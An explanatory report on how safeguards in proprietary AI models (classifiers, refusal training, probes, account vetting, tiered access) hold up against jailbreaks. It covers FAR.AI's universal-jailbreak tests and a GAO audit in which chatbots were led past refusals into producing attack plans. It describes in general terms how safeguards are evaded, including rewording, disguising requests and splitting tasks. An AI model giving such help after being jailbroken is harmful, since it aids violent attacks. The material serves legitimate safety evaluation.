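# How well safeguards in proprietary AI models resist jailbreaks, and what that means for keeping civilian and military AI apart

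## What are safeguards, jailbreaks and civil-military separation?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that answer questions, write software and interpret images. The same abilities can help someone plan a cyberattack, build a weapon or choose what to bomb. Safeguards are the measures these companies use to try to withhold that kind of help, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past them. A model can also give military help without being jailbroken. How well safeguards resist jailbreaks matters to a wider dispute over civil-military separation, i.e. whether anyone can keep the AI that civilians use apart from the AI that armed forces and armed groups use. People use that phrase to mean at least three different things.

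Civilian and military uses of a model can be hard to tell apart, even when the task looks harmless. Suppose someone gives a model an aerial photograph of a town and asks it to mark each vehicle and identify its type. A relief agency might use the results to see whether its trucks arrived, a newspaper to check a government's statement that its tanks have left, and an artillery unit to decide where to fire. All three can send the same photograph and instruction, with nothing in the request to identify the sender.

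### Models and their safeguards

A proprietary model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service or a licensed partner. When someone asks ChatGPT a question on a phone, for example, the question goes to the company's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A student can copy such a model to a laptop and use it offline, where the developer cannot see the student's questions or decline to answer them.

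This difference largely determines which safeguards are possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm", which covers several kinds of measure. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that screens what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it. A company can also check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. If a chatbot refuses to help a man get into his ex-partner's email, and the company suspends his account after his tenth attempt, he has met two safeguards. With a downloaded open-weight model, he would have met only the refusal, and that might not have lasted. People can tamper with such models after release, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus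 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, so a worst-case assessment has to consider what the model will do once someone has retrained it for harm.

If the same man rewords his request until the chatbot explains how to get into the account, he has jailbroken the chatbot. A jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next, so testers are especially interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines these as jailbreaks with an attack success rate above 75 percent, where the rate is the share of harmful requests that get real help under a given attack.

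### Dual use, weapons and targeting

Writers differ on which two kinds of use make a technology "dual-use". *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) contrasts civilian with military uses. Bengio and colleagues contrast beneficial applications of research, in healthcare or energy for instance, with misuse such as the development of biological or chemical weapons. An army doctor who has a model translate a patient's notes is making a harmless military use of it, while a gang that uses one to lock a school's files for ransom is making a harmful use that is not military. Safeguards are meant to prevent harm, so they do not automatically separate civilian from military users.

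Software that plans routes for a bakery's vans is dual use in Hickey's sense, since it could also plan routes for an army's fuel trucks. Hickey gives other examples: a model that assists with medical diagnosis could assist with battlefield triage, and one that handles customer support could do intelligence analysis. Hickey argues that general-purpose models make such conversions easy, which leaves outsiders with little to go on when they try to tell civilian use from military use. Hickey is writing about rival governments, but a company reviewing a request to label vehicles faces much the same problem.

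In interviews for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), people from AI firms distinguished dual-use tools, such as translation and computer vision, from technology intended specifically for combat. Because this distinction depends on what the makers intended, labelling vehicles in a photograph counts as dual-use no matter who sends the photograph.

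Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons are together called CBRNE, or CBRN when explosives are left out. Harmless questions can also involve chemical hazards, such as when a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. According to Timm and colleagues, developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much of an army's everyday work involves neither of these.

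One example is targeting, which means finding, identifying, locating and ranking people or objects for surveillance or attack. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the core of a targeter's job in an intelligence agency as two steps, "find" and "fix". Finding means picking out a person, account, facility or vehicle and learning enough to know why it matters. Fixing means establishing where it is at a particular time. Someone who recognises the café in a friend's holiday photo and works out which street it is on has done a little of both, with no ill intent. Military planners place these steps at the start of a "kill chain", which in the version Anthropic quotes is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

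Armed forces rank possible targets when they lack the time or ammunition to strike them all. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that US forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in the 2026 war in Iran. A model that only labels vehicles does less, but it still does part of the "find" step for an artillery unit.

How much that start is worth is a question of uplift: what a user can do with the model beyond what the same user could do without it. "Without it" does not mean empty-handed. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, compare users of a model with people who have search engines, public documents and ordinary software. They propose a ratio,

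U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform a task with the model's help and H is how well they perform it with conventional tools alone. If amateurs with a manual and a search engine manage to repair two broken washing machines in ten, and amateurs who also have a model repair six in ten, U is 3. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. When nobody could do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether.

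Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" more loosely, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This definition suits investigators of real misuse, but they have to estimate what would have happened without AI, which an experiment could measure. For the artillery unit, uplift might be close to zero on a single photograph, since a trained soldier can recognise a tank, but considerable if there were ten thousand photographs to get through by morning.

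### What people mean by civil-military separation

Many advocates of separation want to keep armed users off civilian products. They worry about users such as insurgents, hostile intelligence services and their contractors, who can all try to open an account on the same service that a shop or a school uses. Developers pursue this aim by looking for such accounts and shutting them down. Anthropic, for instance, describes disrupting operations by suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors. In the photograph example, this kind of separation would succeed if the relief agency and the newspaper got their labels and the artillery unit got nothing.

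Keeping commercial models out of military systems is a different aim, concerned with what an army ought to rely on. A model trained for the general public may invent facts or lean politically, which is especially unwelcome in military work, and an army also has secrets to protect. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a view from open sources that armed forces must develop their own language models rather than adopt commercial ones if they want to embrace the technology. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker likewise argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models. Under this kind of separation, the artillery unit could still use a model to label vehicles, but the model would belong to the army.

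Others accept that armed forces will buy commercial models, but want the developer's limits to apply to them too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about this. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the company wanted the US military to promise not to use its model Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. It also wanted a promise that the military wouldn't spy on Americans with Claude, for example by having it search through bulk data the military had purchased, such as records of people's movements and finances. The first limit might let the artillery unit label vehicles with the model but forbid it to connect the labels to a gun that fires by itself.

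These aims can conflict. An army that trains its own model meets the aim of keeping commercial models out of military systems, but it also avoids any limits a commercial developer might have set. A company can work hard to keep militias from using its chatbot while selling the same model to its own country's defence ministry, and see no contradiction. A claim that separation has failed could refer to any of these aims, so describing the specific aim each time avoids confusion.

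### How military help can leave a proprietary model

Suppose the artillery unit has no model of its own and turns to a proprietary one. It could get its vehicles labelled in four ways.

The unit might break a safeguard. For example, if the developer has trained the model to refuse requests to pick out vehicles for shelling, the unit could rework its request until the model complies.

The model may have no safeguard that covers the task. Developers decide what to block, and if they didn't think of artillery, or didn't think it needed a rule, the unit can state its purpose openly and still get an answer. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that safeguards largely don't cover picking out targets in drone and satellite images.

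The unit might also hide its purpose by sending the same ordinary requests as the newspaper, word for word. Even a fully working safeguard against using the model to choose targets might then never be triggered.

The developer may instead have authorised the user. In that case, the model labels the vehicles because the unit's army has a contract that allows it. The army may not deal with the developer directly. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that Claude aided US targeting from inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai ask how to divide responsibility among developers, integrators, contractors, frontline operators and commanders, and whether a military can get a company to relax its restrictions by arguing that the use is lawful.

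Strictly, only breaking a safeguard is a jailbreak. In the formal definition given in the survey *SoK* (2026), an attacker starts with a harmful request, P, that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation, T, and submits the altered request, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of P. There must therefore be a refusal for the attacker to get around. Where no safeguard covers the task, the model would have answered P without any transformation. The same is true for the authorised unit, because the rules that apply to that customer permit the request.

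Requests with a hidden purpose are harder to classify. The developer does not mean to withhold vehicle labels, and the model rightly gives them to the newspaper too. One could still call the request a jailbreak by defining P as "label the vehicles so that we can shell them" and T as leaving out the second half. That definition would also cover a burglar who asks a chatbot for train times without mentioning the burglary, which seems too broad to be useful.

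A user might instead split a forbidden task into innocuous pieces and combine the answers afterwards. Bengio and colleagues rightly list this among jailbreaking strategies, because the combined answer is what the developer meant to withhold. This user conceals the task itself, whereas the artillery unit conceals only the purpose of its task. In practice the two probably overlap, and a developer who looks at requests one at a time may be unable to tell either from honest work.

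An attack success rate depends on which harmful requests the testers use, and they tend to choose requests from areas where safeguards exist. Timm and colleagues chose CBRNE and cyberattack. A model could have an attack success rate of zero on such a test and still label vehicles for an artillery unit that hid its purpose or had a contract. Better refusal training and classifiers would not change that. If no safeguard covers the task, the developer first has to decide that it should be prohibited. If the request doesn't reveal its purpose, the developer has to learn something about the user. If the user is an army with a contract, the limits depend on what the two sides agreed, on the law, and on whether anyone can check compliance.

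## How do the safeguards in a proprietary model work?

Suppose a hospital's security tester asks a model to find a flaw in the appointment-booking software and write an exploit, which is code that shows how an intruder could use the flaw to break in. She hopes the exploit will persuade her managers to pay for a repair, but a gang that wanted to hold the hospital's records to ransom could send the same request. Developers put several safeguards between such a request and the answer, and each uses different information. OpenAI says no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse of its GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic builds its defences on the same assumption.

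### From the account to the answer

Before anyone can send the request, the company checks the account. The company may have an email address, a payment card, the apparent location of the connection and sometimes an identity document. These don't establish who is using the account now or whether the hospital agreed to the test, and people can evade location checks.

Checking an account once doesn't slow down later requests, but a strict access rule can shut out many people. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals, including those in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both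 models for everyone. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

Once the tester has an account, a classifier screens her request before the model answers. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware down to benign ones such as fixing an already identified flaw. Writing an exploit counts as "high-risk dual use", because both professional testers and criminals do it every day. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. But the classifier can judge only the text, and the gang can claim to work for the hospital as easily as the tester can. Fable 5's classifiers therefore aim to block both. The tester's request then goes to a less capable model, which may not be good enough for the job.

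If the classifier misses the request, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training. This adds no delay because it needs no extra program, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But the model has no more proof of the tester's job than the classifier had. A model trained to be too cautious will also refuse ordinary questions from students and system administrators.

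Refusal training is fragile when it is the only defence. Developers train the model on examples of requests to decline, and it then tends to decline similar ones. Nobody can write an example for every possible wording, and an attacker who gets a refusal can keep trying as long as they have an account. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced the failures of that period's models to two causes: safety training competed with other training goals, and it covered a narrower range of inputs than the models could handle.

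In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggest that refusal training adds little protection against determined attackers. They took a sample of requests from red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A model with no refusal training gave real help with about 16 percent of the requests, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14 percent. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The 16 percent is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for the same thing.

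Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can screen that too, in case it contains a plan that the answer leaves out. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the request, the reasoning and the answer. In their July 2026 tests, they found universal jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's models but not for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence, though. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better but is harder to monitor through its reasoning under some adversarial conditions.

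Screening the answer helps because an exploit is usually recognizable even when the request for it seemed innocent. But users expect to watch the answer appear, so the classifier has to judge it before it is complete, and words already on the screen cannot be taken back. In the trials that Sharma and colleagues ran, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

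OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier to scan every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, have a second classifier that monitors their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. This classifier can halt an answer midway while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. Most users will presumably never notice, but someone with a borderline question has to wait.

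Some misuse becomes apparent only afterwards. A single request for an exploit might come from a tester, but forty requests about forty different hospitals are more suspicious. To find such patterns, Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days by default. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests among the things Anthropic hopes to catch. At OpenAI, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations and sometimes a manual review, which can lead to a ban.

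Reviewing past conversations doesn't slow anyone down, but it can't undo help the model has already given. It also reduces privacy, and some customers have arrangements under which the developer keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned compromise in which automated monitoring would run on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

### Constitutional classifiers

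Anthropic bases its classifiers on what it calls a constitution, a document that describes in ordinary English what to allow and what to block. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues then have a model without refusal training write both permitted and forbidden questions, with answers. Software rewords and translates this material, and a model generates new attacks, so the training data includes both disguised and plain requests. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. If a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate fresh data, which is much quicker than waiting for examples from people trying to build a weapon.

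After each token, the output classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens written so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer would be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. An answer might stay under the threshold through a paragraph of chemical history, then cross it on turning to purification. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers and also more innocent ones.

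The 2025 paper covers two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype meant to block help with CBRN weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten test questions. An estimated 183 people took an active part, and the researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

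The second version was practical to use, raising refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and adding 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, but it covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training, against 14 percent for the model alone. But nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version by hand. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly blocked about 1.74 percent of traffic, several times the 0.38-point increase for the chemical-only version. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers.

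*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. The researchers first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer alongside the request, because some answers that look harmless alone are plainly harmful when read with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

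Their solution was a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations that the model has already computed. It costs almost nothing to run. The probe monitors every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier. For those conversations the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

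Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
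| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design uses far less computation than the older one. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

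The evidence that the final design is harder to break is encouraging but limited. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and the attackers found one. If attempts were independent, a design no better than the older one would do this well by chance about 12 percent of the time. Still, the attackers worked for an estimated 1,736 hours, and none of them got all eight answers at half the detail. But the people in a bounty programme may not be the most dangerous attackers. For the third design in the table, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters had missed, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

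Disguising a question to get it past a classifier can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2 percent. When they disguised the questions in two of the ways attackers had used, its score fell to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The size of the gap between the two disguises worried them, because it suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

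OpenAI's classifiers also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports running an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on one A100 chip.

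### When does a second layer help?

A second layer is worth its cost only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose that two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two layers of safeguards each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 1 percent of harmful requests get through both (0.1 × 0.1). If the two layers miss the same requests, the second adds nothing and 10 percent get through.

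Sharma and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices can still block the way. But classifiers that learn from the same data may well have holes in the same places. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. Two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe agreed with the larger of them. That probably explains why pairing the larger classifier with the probe, which needs almost no extra computation, stopped more attacks than pairing it with another classifier.

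Layers that fail independently on a collection of old attacks may not do so on a new one, because attackers adjust a request until it gets past every layer at once. Multiplying the published miss rates of separate layers will therefore tend to make the whole system look safer than it is. Layers that use different kinds of evidence should do better, since rewording a request doesn't help anyone pass an identity check and a forged passport doesn't make an exploit look harmless.

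### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
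- Harmless requests flagged: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

About 10,100 requests set off an alarm, but only 95 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, are harmful. Another five harmful requests go undetected. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 840 hours to review them all. Banning everyone whose request set off an alarm would ban roughly a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

A second classifier can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If it examined only the 10,100 alarms, kept 95 percent of the true ones and dismissed 99 percent of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The system would miss about five more harmful requests. These figures also assume that the second classifier's errors are independent of the first's.

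Developers can also choose whether their safeguards more often block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fortune (2026) reported sharp complaints about the model's restrictions, some from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. The classifier stopped that technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often.

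A developer can later narrow the margin, as Anthropic did for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the constitution to detail harmless uses, took comments from experts and retrained the classifier. Biology-related diversions to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for what it misses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students did.

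Anthropic chose a wider margin for the cyber safeguards of the later Fable 5.1 than for those of Fable 5, because the newer model was better at cyberattacks. Even so, improved classifiers gave Fable 5.1 fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Access by tier

The hospital's tester is still blocked, because adjusting a threshold can't distinguish her request from the gang's. Developers therefore increasingly verify who users are and relax some safeguards for those they trust. Anthropic now offers one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted security teams and life scientists.

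Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it with a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also covers writing exploits, but only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

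To get her exploit, the tester would need the hospital to apply for Red Team Access. The hospital would have to name its testing team and the team's leader, provide evidence of the team's skill and of its own security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This information supplies much of the context that the classifier lacked, though some of it is still only the hospital's claim. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. In every tier, it still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request that states a malicious intent.

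OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and at first opened it more widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding tiers that gave more powerful tools to users who completed more verification. Vetted laboratories can also apply for a less restricted service, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research.

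When OpenAI relaxes the classifiers, it relies more on its other safeguards. Anyone who takes over a trusted account also gets its privileges, so OpenAI requires defenders with increased access to use sign-in methods that resist phishing. Monitoring also becomes more important, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI may limit the use of its more permissive models where it retains no data. The lack of data is most concerning on other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user and the purpose of the request.

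Anthropic also accepts applications for Red Team Access from government red teams, which must provide much the same evidence about the team and its authority to run each test. The published requirements don't distinguish between civilian and military agencies. A military red team could therefore qualify for help with exploits that Anthropic withholds from most civilians.

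## How well do the safeguards hold when testers try to break them?

Two outside tests of proprietary models in 2026 measured different things, so their results are probably both sound even though they seem to contradict each other. In July, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried 1,500 different attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looking for a universal jailbreak, which is one fixed attack that works on most harmful requests in a field. It found none for either model. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether a persistent person could get one usable plan, and reported in November that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all helped its staff plan violent attacks.

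### FAR.AI's tests

A weapons project would involve many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak does not have to find a new way past the safeguards for each one. Timm and colleagues therefore counted universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack.

The researchers prepared 72 harmful requests for each domain, 360 in all. Half state a plainly harmful aim. The other half state no aim but ask for technical information with little legitimate use, so that nobody could defend an answer as ordinary chemistry or network administration. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests and agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where industry and teachers have legitimate reasons to ask similar things. But when the researchers sent the requests in those two domains without any jailbreak,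 every model refused almost all of them.

The attacks combine techniques mostly from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled another 500. Every attack was static, meaning its text stayed the same whatever the model replied.

Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken about 2.2 million exchanges, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75 percent, in any one of the five domains.

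| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues intend them for comparing models, not for estimating what a beginner would pay. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they could calculate only a minimum because they had found nothing to price. They report that the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

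Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. Against Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2 percent and 46 percent. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains at once, but they mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of weak model and domain, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of the random and expert attacks, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. A developer could therefore find many of its weak spots with cheap automated testing before hiring experts.

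Newer models aren't always harder to break. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models. Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in four of the five domains and improved only in biology, where the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero.

### What a count of zero shows

Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks doesn't mean that none exists. The 1,000 were a sample from more than 100 million possible combinations. Statistics can put a limit on how common universal jailbreaks might be in that whole pool. When a sample of n attacks contains no successes, the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, is

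z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96. For 1,000 attacks this comes to

3.84 / 1,003.84 ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 percent.

If 0.38 percent of the pool were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 2 percent of the time. A much higher share is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's result, but any lower share fits it. At 0.38 percent, a pool of 100 million would still contain 380,000 universal jailbreaks, and someone drawing attacks at random would find one about every 260 tries.

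The limit is low enough to distinguish Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same method gives a range of about 1.1 to 2.8 percent for Gemini, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

This calculation covers only the pool FAR.AI drew from. It doesn't cover the expert's 500 attacks, because the expert chose them by judgement rather than at random. Their failure may still be the stronger evidence, since 385 of the same attacks worked against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues consider these particularly effective against the best-defended models, though much more expensive.

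FAR.AI's scoring probably made its 75 percent threshold stricter in practice. The researchers had too many replies to read, so they used a model to check whether each one complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content they expected. They then tested the model against 600 replies that team members had labelled by hand. It wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the replies that weren't jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6 percent of the real ones. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent.

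The scorer missed 33 percent of real jailbreaks in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would tend to score 67 percent, too low to count as a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But the finding of none for Grok 4.5 in biology deserves less confidence than that model's other results. The scorer's miss rate for Claude and GPT is harder to estimate, because attacks on the versions in the hand-labelled sample rarely succeeded.

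An attack can also fall short of the bar and still be useful to an attacker. One that worked on 40 of the 72 requests, more than half, wouldn't appear in the table.

FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising a question can make the answer worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. If that is right, developers can't assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers.

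FAR.AI has used its test to set a pass-fail standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably get usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattack. A developer that fails has neglected defences that its competitors already use and have described in public. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, and FAR.AI doesn't claim that it does. The results in the table therefore seem to show a definite fault in the safeguards for Grok and Gemini, but for Claude and GPT only that common static attacks are no longer enough to break them.

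Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They consider current defences much more robust than earlier ones, though still imperfect. They also reason that a developer whose safeguards fail against biological weapons and cyberattack, where the industry has tried hardest, probably has weak safeguards elsewhere too. But strong safeguards in those two areas don't imply strong ones elsewhere, since Vals AI found few safeguards against military targeting.

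### The GAO audit

GAO ran the tests for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in the spring, and the report became public on November 18. It tested the four most-used AI platforms as of April: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two of them a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid.

GAO labelled the platforms A to D without identifying them, so nobody can use the audit to rank the companies. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the experiment once with each platform and withheld information about the models. Readers therefore can't tell which version of Claude or ChatGPT produced a plan, or whether another attempt would have had the same result.

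Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, recounts that the investigators opened ordinary individual accounts under cover and began with prewritten prompts from published sources. When these failed on all four platforms, the investigators improvised, adjusting their requests to each platform's answers. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a platform had produced nothing feasible, but each produced something feasible in under 12.

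All four platforms supplied a method of attack and a specific target, and some suggested a time. GAO checked parts of the plans with a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Its staff also visited suggested locations and confirmed that suggested materials were on sale. They built nothing, and they couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. According to Brinsa, GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan. The attack's success would also depend on factors such as the weather and the police.

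GAO reports that its prompts triggered refusals, the removal of information or account suspensions in every case, but that its investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the undercover account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, when the investigators already had their plans. GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error caused the deletions.

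OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that three of them, less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. Those three may have contained everything that mattered, or the plan may have come together from answers that OpenAI would allow one by one. In the second case, making the model better at refusing individual requests might not have helped much. The count alone doesn't show which happened, but a safeguard that checks the whole conversation would be useful either way.

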